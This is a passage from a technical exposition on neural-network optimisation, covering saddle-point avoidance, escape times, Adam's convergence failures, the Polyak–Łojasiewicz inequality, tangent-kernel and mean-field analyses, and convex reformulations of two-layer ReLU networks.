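| Any depth, one output, activations with a straight sloping segment | At least two units per hidden layer, and no straight-line function fits the data | Bad local minima exist (Christof and Kowalczyk) |
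| Any depth, one output, an activation with a constant segment, such as ReLU | The desired outputs are not all equal | Bad local minima exist (Christof and Kowalczyk) |

The last two rows also assume mild conditions on the loss. The table's results prove "no bad local minima" only for linear networks. For an ordinary ReLU network with one output, it is false on almost any data of practical interest. The condition for the weaker guarantee about valleys is hard to meet, since a classifier trained on 100,000 prompts would need 100,000 units in its single hidden layer.

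Christof and Kowalczyk explain how to extend their result to several outputs and to residual networks. None of the theorems in the table covers transformers, the architecture used in current language models. Their attention layers compute from the input how strongly each position influences the others. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions with no exactly straight segment, so the construction that traps a ReLU network does not carry over directly.

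## Proofs about gradient descent at saddle points and on flat regions

Even if every local minimum is global, gradient descent may not reach one, because it can slow down or stop at saddle points and in flat regions. From a random start, it almost never ends at a saddle where the loss curves downward in some direction, but it can take a very long time to get past one. No comparable guarantee exists for flat regions.

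### What gradient descent guarantees on any smooth loss

Suppose that every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between $-M$ and $M$ everywhere. One step of gradient descent with step size $h$ then satisfies

$$f(w_{k+1}) \le f(w_k) - h\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2 + \frac{M h^2}{2}\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2 .$$

The second term on the right is the fall that the slope alone would produce, and the third is the most that curvature can take back. With $h = 1/M$, the loss falls by at least $\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2/2M$. Over $k$ steps these falls cannot add up to more than the initial excess loss $f(w_0)-f^*$, where $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Since the smallest of the $k$ squared gradients is no larger than their average,

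$$\min_{0\le i<k}\|\nabla f(w_i)\|^2 \le \frac{2M\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{k}.$$

The derivation does not use convexity, and the number of weights does not appear in the result. Halving the bound on the gradient's length takes four times as many steps.

With $M=100$, an initial excess loss of 1 and a million steps, at least one step starts from a point where the gradient's length is at most 0.014. The gradient is about this long at the point $(0.01, 0.01)$ in the two-weight network, where the excess loss is almost 0.5. The step with the shortest gradient need not be the last, because the gradient often shrinks as a run approaches a saddle and grows again as it leaves. A run may also never converge, for example on the loss $e^w$, which has no minimiser. If a run does converge, the gradient at its limit is zero, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the limit need not be a local minimum.

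Without a valid strong-convexity constant $m$, a small gradient can occur with almost any excess loss. The gradient is zero at the global minimum $(1,1)$ of the two-weight network, and also at $w=-1$ for the single ReLU unit trained to output 1, where the excess loss is one half.

We can sometimes use the Hessian to tell such points apart. At $(0.01,0.01)$ it has an eigenvalue close to $-1$, so the loss curves downward in some direction and there must be a lower value nearby. But for the ReLU unit at $w=-1$, the Hessian is zero as well.

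### Why random starts avoid strict saddles

A strict saddle is a saddle point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. They assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that the step size is below $1/M$, and that the starting point is drawn from a distribution, such as a normal distribution, that gives no probability to sets of zero volume.

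The reason is easiest to see on a quadratic loss with its saddle at the origin. Each step multiplies the component of $w$ along an eigenvector by $1-h\lambda$, where $h$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. This factor is between 0 and 1 when $\lambda$ is positive, so the component shrinks, and greater than 1 when $\lambda$ is negative, so the component grows. A run therefore converges to the saddle only if it starts with no component along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. In two dimensions such starting points form at most a line, and a random starting point has probability zero of lying on it.

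On a general loss, the set of bad starts is curved. The centre-stable manifold theorem, from dynamical systems, shows that any run that stays forever in a certain region around the saddle must lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. A run that starts far away and converges to the saddle must therefore land on this surface after some number of steps. Lee and colleagues trace the surface backwards to find where such runs can start. When $h<1/M$, a gradient step is smoothly reversible, so the set of points that reach the surface after any fixed number of steps has zero volume, as the surface itself does. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps also has zero volume.

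In the two-weight network, the starting points near the origin from which gradient descent converges to the origin lie on the line $w_1=-w_2$. A step from $(a,-a)$ stays on this line and multiplies $a$ by $1-h(1+a^2)$. With $h=0.1$, a run from $(1,-1)$ moves to $(0.8,-0.8)$ and then to about $(0.67,-0.67)$. Later steps shrink $a$ by about a tenth each, so the run converges to the origin.

The 2016 theorem does not cover this example, because no single $M$ bounds the curvature of the two-weight loss. It also requires the saddles to be countable, but the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can turn one saddle into a continuous curve of them. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that are not isolated and to some losses without a global curvature bound.

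Muşat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed the curvature bound. They proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every fixed step size, however large, although a run with too large a step may fail to converge. Their result also covers a version of line search, a method that tries a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls enough.

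Learning-rate schedules need a different proof because the step size keeps changing. In *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, Muşat and Boumal (2026) gave one for step sizes that shrink towards zero, including when the saddles are not isolated. Panageas and colleagues had claimed the non-isolated case in early versions of a 2019 paper, but they confirmed to Muşat and Boumal that their proof did not cover it. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, since a run could otherwise stop anywhere.

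### How long an escape takes

Gradient descent may stay near a saddle for a long time before leaving it. Near the origin of the two-weight loss, with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies an offset along $(1,1)$ by about 1.1, so an offset of one millionth takes about 145 steps to reach order one.

For example, a run from $(1.000001,-0.999999)$ starts with a loss of 2, which soon drops to about $1/2$. The loss stays within 0.001 of $1/2$ from roughly step 30 to step 100, then falls almost to zero by step 170. Around step 65 the gradient's length is only about 0.0014, so someone watching the run could easily conclude that training had finished.

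An offset ten times smaller adds only 24 steps, so a single strict saddle is rarely a serious obstacle at a fixed step size. With a decaying step size of $0.1/k$ at step $k$, however, an offset of one millionth would need about $10^{60}$ steps to reach order one, even though the run still avoids the saddle in the limit.

A sequence of saddles can cause exponential delays even at a fixed step size $h$. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a loss that equals $-\gamma x^2+Ay^2$ near its first saddle, with $A>\gamma>0$. Gradient descent can leave this saddle only along $x$, while each step multiplies $y$ by $1-2hA$. It can leave the second saddle only along $y$, which is by then tiny and grows by a factor of only $1+2h\gamma$ per step. If it passes the first saddle at step $t$, it cannot pass the second before about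 step $(1+A/\gamma)t$.

With $d$ saddles in $d$ dimensions, these delays multiply, and the run needs more than $(1+A/\gamma)^{d-1}$ steps. Du and colleagues use $A\approx2.718$ and $\gamma=1$, which gives about 136,000 steps for ten saddles and about $10^{28}$ for fifty. To make the loss smooth, they join the quadratic pieces with polynomials, forming a tube that leads from one saddle to the next. They then reflect the tube in every axis so that the saddles lie inside the domain instead of on its edge. The delay affects runs that start from almost any point in a cube around the first saddle. In simulations with five and ten dimensions, each plateau in the loss was longer than the previous one by a roughly constant factor.

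This is a worst-case construction, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training data produce such a chain. The minima also lie outside the cube of starting points, and Du and colleagues leave open whether the delay persists when the minima lie inside it. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) shows that gradient descent may take exponential time to escape a saddle even on a well-behaved function of two variables.

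### Escaping with added noise

Random noise removes the exponential delay because it restores an offset that earlier steps have shrunk. In simulations by Du and colleagues, gradient descent with added noise took about the same time at every saddle.

In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved a general bound for this method. Their algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position and continues. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, the algorithm stops and outputs the weights from before the random move.

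With high probability, the returned point has a gradient no longer than $\epsilon$ and no Hessian eigenvalue below $-\sqrt{\rho\epsilon}$. The constant $\rho$ bounds how quickly the Hessian can change from one point to another. If $\Delta$ is the initial excess loss, $d$ the number of weights and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure, the number of steps is at most a constant times

$$\frac{M\Delta}{\epsilon^2}\,\log^4\!\left(\frac{dM\Delta}{\epsilon^2\delta}\right).$$

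Apart from the logarithm, this is the same rate as for finding a small gradient. Going from a million weights to a billion multiplies $\log^4 d$ by about five. An earlier bound by Ge and colleagues (2015) grew at least as fast as $d^4$, which the same change multiplies by $10^{12}$.

The proof shows that very few points in the ball lead to slow escapes. If two starting points differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, their runs move further apart at every step, so at least one must soon leave the saddle. Jin and colleagues use this to show that, on any line in that direction, the points that get stuck lie in an interval of length at most $\delta r/\sqrt d$, where $r$ is the ball's radius. The stuck points therefore form a thin, curved "pancake" with a tiny share of the ball's volume, and the random move is unlikely to land in it.

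Mini-batches also make training random, but their noise does not necessarily help it escape saddle points. In the two-weight network, every training example's gradient is a multiple of $(w_2,w_1)$. On the line $w_1=-w_2$, all the gradients point along the line, so no choice of batch can move a run off it. At the origin, the gradients are all zero. Lee and colleagues note more generally that batch noise often has too little variance in some directions. Du and colleagues expect stochastic gradient descent to take exponential time in the worst case too, unless its noise acts in every direction.

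Escaping saddles leads to a global minimum if the loss has no bad local minima and all its saddles are strict. The University of Washington lecture slides *Non-convex Optimization Landscape* list several such problems, including matrix factorisation, which searches for a matrix $U$ such that $UU^\top$ equals a given matrix. Jin and colleagues prove that their method solves matrix factorisation from any starting point, even $U=0$, a saddle that plain gradient descent would never leave. Linear networks with one hidden layer also meet both conditions under Kawaguchi's assumptions, but deeper ones can have non-strict saddles.

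### Saddles without negative curvature

Gradient descent from a random start can converge to a saddle whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The simplest example is $f(x)=x^3$, whose first and second derivatives are both zero at $x=0$. The function takes lower values to the left of zero, but gradient descent with small steps converges to zero from a positive start that is not too far away. These starts fill an interval, so a random start can land among them.

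The three-weight loss $\frac12(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ also has a zero Hessian at the origin, but gradient descent with very small steps almost never ends there. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg prove this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025).

Near the origin, the loss is one half minus $w_1w_2w_3$, plus a much smaller term. Achour and colleagues study how $-w_1w_2w_3$ varies with the direction from the origin. A run could be trapped if it approached the origin along a direction where this term was positive or zero and no slight turn made it smaller. In the direction $(1,1,-1)$ the term is positive, but a slight turn makes it smaller, and the same is true of every other direction where the term is positive or zero. By contrast, $x^3$ has only two directions, left and right, and a run on the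 right, where $x^3$ is positive, cannot turn gradually towards the left.

For deep linear networks, Achour and colleagues show that the origin has no such trap as long as the matrix $XY^\top$ of the training data is not zero. But their proof that gradient descent avoids the origin also requires the directions at which the leading term is stationary to be isolated. That it avoids the origin without this requirement is still a conjecture.

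A run that avoids such a saddle can still be extremely slow. If all three weights equal a small number $t$, a step increases each by about $ht^2$, compared with $ht$ in the two-weight network. Starting from one millionth with $h=0.1$, the weights need about ten million steps to reach order one, instead of about 145. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites several experiments in which stochastic gradient descent did end at saddles without negative curvature.

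### Kinks and flat regions

The results so far assume a smooth loss, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks where a unit switches on or off. Even the small-gradient guarantee can fail at a kink. For the convex function $f(w)=|w|$, the slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size can jump back and forth across the minimum without ever reaching a point where the gradient is small.

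Saddles also need a new definition, because the Hessian does not exist at a kink. Requiring only that the loss fall quadratically in some direction is not enough. Muşat and Boumal's 2025 paper cites an example by Davis and Drusvyatskiy in which the function has a continuous gradient, but gradient descent converges to such a point from a set of starting points with positive volume. Davis and Drusvyatskiy, and later Davis and colleagues in 2025, proved saddle-avoidance results for some non-smooth methods under a stricter definition.

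Flat regions are a separate problem, since neither noise nor curvature gives the method a direction of descent. Suppose the perturbed method of Jin and colleagues starts training the single ReLU unit at $w=-1$ and draws its random move from a ball of radius 0.01. The move does not change the loss, and the method returns $-1$. This point satisfies both of the method's conditions, although its excess loss is one half.

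Smoothing out the kink makes the loss satisfy the theorems, but it doesn't make training fast. If we replace ReLU with the smooth function $\log(1+e^w)$ and again train the unit to output 1, the loss has no saddles, and its gradient is zero only at the global minimum. But at $w=-20$ the gradient's length is about two billionths, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs about five billion steps to leave this flat region. The same problem arises when the objective itself is nearly flat, for instance because a reward model gives almost equal scores to all of a policy's responses.

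### Adam

Much deep learning uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of that gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own effective step size. The derivation of the small-gradient guarantee does not apply to Adam, because a step need not follow the gradient or lower the loss.

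*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for any fixed averaging rate for the squared gradients, there is a problem on which Adam does not converge to a point of zero gradient. The example has one weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The loss on each random example is usually $-w$, which pushes the weight up gently, but occasionally $Cw^2/2$ with a large $C$, which pushes it down hard. Adam divides its updates by the recent size of the gradient, which weakens the rare hard pushes much more than the gentle ones. The weight therefore drifts to $w=1$, although the average loss is convex and has its minimum at a smaller weight.

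*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) finds that suitable settings for Adam depend on the problem. Even when Adam converges, it generally reaches only a neighbourhood of the points of zero gradient, and shrinking the steps does not fix this. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) calls a rigorous analysis of methods like Adam a fundamental open problem. Its main result is only that Adam's weights stay bounded on a class of strongly convex problems.

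Experiments in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) suggest that Adam can stall even when better solutions are reachable. Tuned Adam sometimes stopped moving at points where the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues, while methods that use the Hessian found better solutions. On one three-dimensional shape, Adam's reconstruction error was 5.5 times theirs. These results do not contradict the avoidance theorems, which concern gradient descent after infinitely many steps.

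*A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) tests more directly whether bad minima cause the stalls. In twelve Adam runs on the task of recovering a matrix from 48 measurements, relative errors were still between 5 and 22 per cent after 60,000 steps. Starting from the same stalled weights, one solver that uses curvature recovered the matrix almost exactly in all twelve cases, and another did so in eleven. The paper concludes that the stall comes entirely from how Adam scales each weight separately. That is the most likely explanation, though a solver that takes long steps could also jump out of a shallow bad minimum.

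### Checking that a point is a local minimum

When training stops at a point with zero gradient, the eigenvalues of the Hessian often determine whether that point is a local minimum. It is one if all the eigenvalues are positive, and it is not if any is negative. When the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the answer depends on higher derivatives, and no efficient general test is known.

If a loss has the form $\sum_{i,j} q_{ij}w_i^2w_j^2$, its gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin. Multiplying all the weights by $t$ multiplies the loss by $t^4$, so the origin is a local minimum exactly when the loss is never negative. This is easy to check with two weights. For example, $w_1^4+w_2^4-c\,w_1^2w_2^2$ is never negative if $c\le2$ and takes negative values if $c>2$. With many weights, the loss may be negative only for particular combinations of them, and deciding whether any such combination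 exists is NP-hard. Lee and colleagues cite this hardness to explain why they had to assume strict saddles.

The second-derivative test is usually inconclusive for networks with a rescaling symmetry. At $(1,1)$ in the two-weight network, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola of global minima. Safran and Shamir could certify their bad minima because their networks had no adjustable outgoing weights and therefore no such symmetry.

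Looking for negative curvature takes much less computation. The full Hessian of a network with a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, but multiplying it by a vector takes roughly as much computation as a gradient. Repeating such multiplications can estimate the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is clearly below zero, training has not reached a local minimum. Otherwise, the point could still be a bad local minimum, and the Hessian gives no bound on how much lower the loss could go.

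## Special cases in which network training is provably as easy as a convex problem

Ordinary ReLU networks have bad local minima and flat regions, and gradient descent can end up in either. But theorists have proved that in some special cases training reaches a global minimum, sometimes as fast as on a strongly convex function. Some of these proofs assume an inequality that ties the gradient to the excess loss, and others make the network extremely wide. Others treat the hidden units as a continuous distribution or rewrite the training problem as a convex one. Each approach restores some of the four guarantees, but each has limitations.

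### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The PL inequality, which can hold without convexity, requires that for some constant $m>0$ and all weights $w$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 \ge m\,\big(f(w)-f^*\big),$$

where $f^*$ is again the lowest possible loss. Wherever the gradient is zero, the excess loss is zero too, so such a loss has no bad local minima and no saddles.

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, derive the geometric rate in a few lines. When $M$ bounds the curvature, a step of size $1/M$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2/2M$, which by the PL inequality is at least $m/M$ times the excess loss, so

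$$f(w_{k+1})-f^* \le \Big(1-\frac mM\Big)\big(f(w_k)-f^*\big).$$

With $m=0.1$ and $M=10$, each step removes at least 1 per cent of the excess loss, so 459 steps make it at least a hundred times smaller. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) prove a converse in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*. For smooth losses, gradient descent with a fixed step size converges geometrically to the lowest value only if the PL inequality holds.

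Random batches slow convergence, as they do under strong convexity. But if the network can fit every training example exactly, the batch noise vanishes at the solution and convergence is geometric again.

The PL inequality does not guarantee a unique minimiser. For example, $\frac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$ satisfies it with $m=2$ but has a whole line of minimisers. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows that gradient descent still converges to one of the minimisers, and that the distance from $w$ to the nearest one is at most $\|\nabla f(w)\|/m$.

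Checking the gap requires knowing $m$, which is hard to find. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, list this among the criticisms of their earlier work. Unlike convexity, the PL property is not always preserved when functions are added, so showing that the loss on each example is PL does not show that the training loss is. Francis Bach pointed out to them in 2015 that $m$ can also be tiny. If $m/M$ is one billionth, a million steps are guaranteed to reduce the gap by only 0.1 per cent, and the slower-looking $1/k$ bound for convex functions may be more useful.

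For standard networks, the inequality fails at some weights because the training loss has points of zero gradient that are not global minima. It can still hold in the region that a training run passes through.

### The inequality in the two-weight network

For the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the squared length of the gradient is $(w_1w_2-1)^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. Therefore

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2=(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,f(w).$$

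The lowest loss is zero, so $w_1^2+w_2^2$ acts as a local PL constant. This constant is zero at the saddle and at least 2 at every global minimum, because $w_1^2+w_2^2\ge 2w_1w_2$.

With very small steps, the loss falls at a relative rate proportional to this constant. The constant is 4 at $(2,0)$ and 0.01 at $(0.1,0)$, so the loss initially falls 400 times faster in a run from the first point. Both runs finish where the constant is at least 2, but at different points on the hyperbola. Convergence near the minima is still fast here, even though the solution is not unique.

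The loss is not convex even close to its minima. At $(1.01,1.01)$ the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about $-0.02$, and similar points lie arbitrarily close to $(1,1)$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, explain why this is typical of networks with more weights than training examples. The global minima of such a network's loss usually form a curved set, whereas the minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set. The PL inequality allows curved sets of minimisers, so it can hold even where the loss is not locally convex.

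*Fit without fear* (2021) points out that the inequality is hard to check in practice because it contains $f^*$, which one cannot determine from measurements at a single point. Liu and colleagues therefore replace $f^*$ with zero. One can check their version, PL\*, at any point from the loss and the gradient, but it can hold throughout a region around the starting point only if the network can fit the data exactly.

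### Very wide networks

The two-weight calculation extends to $n$ training examples if $f$ is half the sum of the squared errors. Let $J$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$. The $n\times n$ matrix $K=JJ^\top$ is the tangent kernel. Its entries describe how a small training step on one example changes the output on another. If $e$ is the vector of errors, the gradient of the loss is $J^\top e$, and so

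$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2=\tfrac12\,e^\top K e\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\,f(w).$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is thus a local PL constant. In the two-weight network, $K$ is the single number $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

This eigenvalue is positive only if the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples. With $d$ weights and $n$ examples, Liu and colleagues expect the points where it is zero to form a set with $d-n+1$ fewer dimensions than the whole space, so each additional weight increases the difference by one. With two weights and one example, the set should consist of isolated points, and the only such point is the origin.

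The eigenvalue must also stay positive along the whole run. A run with very small steps travels at most $\sqrt{2f(w_0)/m}$ if the eigenvalue is at least $m$ along its path. So if the eigenvalue is at least $m$ everywhere within that distance of the start, the run stays in this region and its loss falls geometrically to zero. Liu and colleagues prove similar results for ordinary and stochastic gradient descent.

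Great width keeps $K$ nearly constant inside the ball. Suppose that a network has one hidden layer of $k$ units and divides the sum of their outputs by $\sqrt k$. Moving one unit's weights by $1/\sqrt k$ changes the output by about $1/k$, so if all $k$ units do this in helpful directions, the output changes by about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 0.01 from a starting value of about 1. Over so short a distance, the network's output $\Phi_i$ on example $i$ is almost linear in the weights:

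$$\Phi_i(w)\approx\Phi_i(w_0)+\nabla\Phi_i(w_0)^\top(w-w_0).$$

The squared error of the right-hand side is convex in $w$. The approximation is still nonlinear in the input, so it can fit curved data.

Jacot and colleagues introduced the name "neural tangent kernel" in 2018 when they studied the limit of infinite width. In that limit, $K$ stays fixed during training and does not depend on the random starting weights. Two networks that both start with an output of zero then learn the same function, so infinite width restores a single solution for the function, though not for the weights.

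The width that a finite network needs depends on the proof. Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $m$ within distance $R$ of the start if the second derivatives of the network's outputs are at most

$$\frac{\lambda_0-m}{2L\sqrt n\,R}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue at the start of training, and $L$ bounds how quickly the vector of outputs changes with the weights. For one hidden layer of $k$ smooth units with fixed outgoing weights, the second derivatives shrink like $1/\sqrt k$, while $L$ and the required $R$ grow at most like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. A width proportional to $n^3$ is therefore enough if $\lambda_0$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. For 10,000 examples, this is roughly a trillion hidden units.

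This estimate is crude, and other proofs need fewer weights. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Kawaguchi and Huang in which the number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of examples. But $\lambda_0$ can shrink as well. If two inputs are almost identical, their rows in $J$ are too, and the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero.

Near their starting point, sufficiently wide networks regain the convex guarantees that there are no bad local minima and that training converges quickly. They also regain a way to check how far the loss is from its minimum, because the minimum is zero, so the gap is the current loss. The argument fails if the training set contains the same input twice with different labels, since no network can fit both.

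### The lazy-training objection

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the weights barely move because of how the model's output is scaled, not because the network is wide. Almost any smooth model behaves like its linear approximation if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$. They call this lazy training.

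The two-weight network can be lazy even though it is not wide. Suppose it outputs $\alpha w_1w_2$ and is trained from $(1,0)$ to output 1, with very small steps. The weights end near $(1.27,0.79)$ if $\alpha=1$. If $\alpha=100$, they end near $(1.00005,0.01)$, and those of the linear approximation end at $(1,0.01)$. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over any fixed training time, the movement of the weights shrinks like $1/\alpha$ and their difference from those of the linear approximation shrinks like $1/\alpha^2$.

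In lazy training, the hidden units barely move, so they keep the features they had at random initialisation and the network learns only how to combine them. Chizat and colleagues tested the effect of this by training two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units. With two-dimensional inputs, lazy and non-lazy networks both reached almost zero training loss, but only the non-lazy one found the teacher's units. With 100-dimensional inputs, larger initial weights made training lazier and test results worse, until the results matched those of the linear approximation.

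Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition also did worse when made lazy, and then did no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks. Their theorems also show that a lazy model with too few weights to fit the data still converges geometrically, but generally to a local minimum that is not global.

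One reply is that geometric convergence requires the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ to stay positive but doesn't require $K$ to stay constant. Liu and colleagues show that applying a well-behaved nonlinear function to a wide network's output can make $K$ vary substantially while preserving the PL inequality. This weakens the objection only slightly, because their proof still starts from a wide network whose weights stay near their starting values. Aich and colleagues claim less for their own version of the theory, presenting it as one sufficient condition for fast training rather than a general explanation.

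### Proxy convexity

A different reply is to prove something weaker about networks whose weights may move a long way. Frei and Gu (2021), in *Proxy Convexity*, look for a related quantity that gradient descent makes small even when it may not minimise the loss itself. They call $f$ proxy convex if there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that, for all weights $w$ and $v$,

$$\nabla f(w)^\top(w-v)\ge g(w)-h(v).$$

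If $g$ and $h$ both equal $f$, this is the tangent inequality for convex functions. In general, under a smoothness condition or a bound on the gradient, gradient descent finds weights where $g$ is at most slightly above the minimum of $h$ within a chosen distance of the origin. The number of steps grows polynomially with that distance and the required accuracy.

Frei and Gu also define a proxy version of the PL inequality, which is useful for classification. Suppose that the labels $y$ are $1$ and $-1$, the network outputs a score $N(x)$, and the loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$. As the proxy, take

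$$g(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{1+e^{y_iN(x_i)}}.$$

Every misclassified training example adds at least $1/(2n)$ to $g$, so the share of training examples misclassified is at most $2g$. If $\|\nabla f(w)\|\ge Cg(w)$ for a known constant $C>0$, the length of the gradient also bounds this share, which is at most $2\|\nabla f(w)\|/C$.

We can calculate such a constant for one kind of network. It has one hidden layer, fixed outgoing weights $a_j$ whose squares add up to 1, and an activation function whose slope is always at least $c>0$. Suppose also that some vector $v$ of length 1 separates the classes with margin $\gamma$, so that $y_i\,v^\top x_i\ge\gamma$ for every example. Moving each unit's incoming weights in the direction $a_jv$ then moves every example's score towards its correct label at a rate of at least $c\gamma$, so the gradient's length is at least $c\gamma g$. If $c=0.5$ and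 $\gamma=0.2$, a gradient of length 0.001 means that at most 2 per cent of the training examples are misclassified.

This bound holds at any width and for any weights, so it does not depend on lazy training, but it requires data that a linear classifier could separate. Proxy convexity restores a form of the speed guarantee and sometimes a checkable bound, but both apply to the proxy, so the training loss may still be well above its lowest value.

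### Training as the movement of a distribution

Whether a wide network trains lazily can depend on a single scaling factor. Chizat and colleagues show that a network that divides the sum of its $k$ hidden units' outputs by $\sqrt k$ becomes lazy as $k$ grows. If it divides by $k$ instead, each unit has so little influence that its weights must change substantially to affect the output. The network can then learn new features at any width, and its limit as $k$ grows is called the mean-field limit.

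In this limit, the network is a distribution $\mu$ over possible hidden units. If $\theta$ stands for all of a unit's weights and $\phi(\theta;x)$ for its contribution to the output, the network outputs

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\phi(\theta_j;x)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\int\phi(\theta;x)\,d\mu(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\mu$, so any loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $\mu$.

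Reordering the units ruled out convexity in the weights, but it isn't a problem here because it leaves the distribution unchanged. Averaging the weights of the two reordered absolute-value networks made both units useless. Averaging their distributions instead takes half the units from each network, so there are still equal numbers of units with incoming weights 1 and $-1$, and the result computes the same function.

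Gradient descent cannot use this convexity directly. It moves each unit continuously and cannot delete units in one place and recreate them in another, so it can stop at a suboptimal distribution. For instance, if all units start with identical weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, study networks with infinitely many units, trained by gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. They prove that if the distribution of the units' weights converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided that the starting distribution is spread widely enough and the units have a scaling property called homogeneity. ReLU units have this property, since doubling a unit's outgoing weight doubles its contribution.

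The proof uses this scaling to show that the distribution cannot settle at a suboptimal point. Suppose the distribution has nearly settled but adding some new unit would lower the loss. Any existing unit close to that one can lower the loss by growing, so it grows and the distribution keeps changing. The wide initial spread ensures that such units always exist.

The theorem assumes convergence instead of proving it, and gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient number of units. Chizat and Bach's experiments are more encouraging because training with a moderate number of units already behaved as the theory predicts. It also gave far better results than training only the outgoing weights of a very large set of fixed units.

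The mean-field limit thus rules out bad local minima only under certain conditions, and it does not guarantee fast convergence or a single solution. In principle, one can test whether a solution is a global minimum by checking that no new unit can lower the loss. But this requires a search over all possible units, which Chizat and Bach note is NP-hard in general for units of this kind.

### Rewriting a two-layer network as a convex program

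Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be exactly equivalent to a finite convex problem. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, restate the result. Let the rows of $X$ be the $n$ training inputs. Hidden unit $j$ has incoming weights $u_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$, and training minimises

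$$\ell\Big(\sum_j (Xu_j)_+\,a_j,\;y\Big)+\frac\beta2\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|^2+a_j^2\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a convex loss and $(\cdot)_+$ applies ReLU to each entry. The second term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The first step is to fix the activation pattern, that is, the list of training examples for which a unit is on. Write pattern $i$ as a diagonal matrix $D_i$, with a 1 for each example on which the unit is on and a 0 for the others. A unit with this pattern outputs $D_iXu$, which is linear in $u$. To have the pattern, $u$ must satisfy

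$$(2D_i-I)Xu\ge0.$$

These are linear inequalities, one per example, and the vectors that satisfy them form a convex cone $\mathcal K_i$.

The second step removes the product of incoming and outgoing weights. If $a$ is positive, the unit's output depends only on $p=au$. Among all ways of splitting $p$ into $a$ and $u$, the cheapest makes $a$ equal to $\|u\|$, and the weight-decay term is then $\beta\|p\|$. Two units with the same pattern and positive outgoing weights can merge into one by adding their vectors. Their combined output does not change, the sum stays in the cone, and the penalty does not increase. One vector $p_i$ per pattern is therefore enough for positive outgoing weights, and one vector $q_i$ for negative ones. The problem becomes

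$$\min_{p_i,\,q_i\in\mathcal K_i}\ \ell\Big(\sum_i D_iX(p_i-q_i),\;y\Big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|p_i\|+\|q_i\|\big).$$

This problem is convex. Its second term is called a group penalty because it tends to set whole vectors to zero, which removes the corresponding units. Each remaining $p_i$ gives a unit with outgoing weight $\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$ and incoming weights $p_i/\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$. The original network needs enough units to hold this solution, and $n+1$ always suffice.

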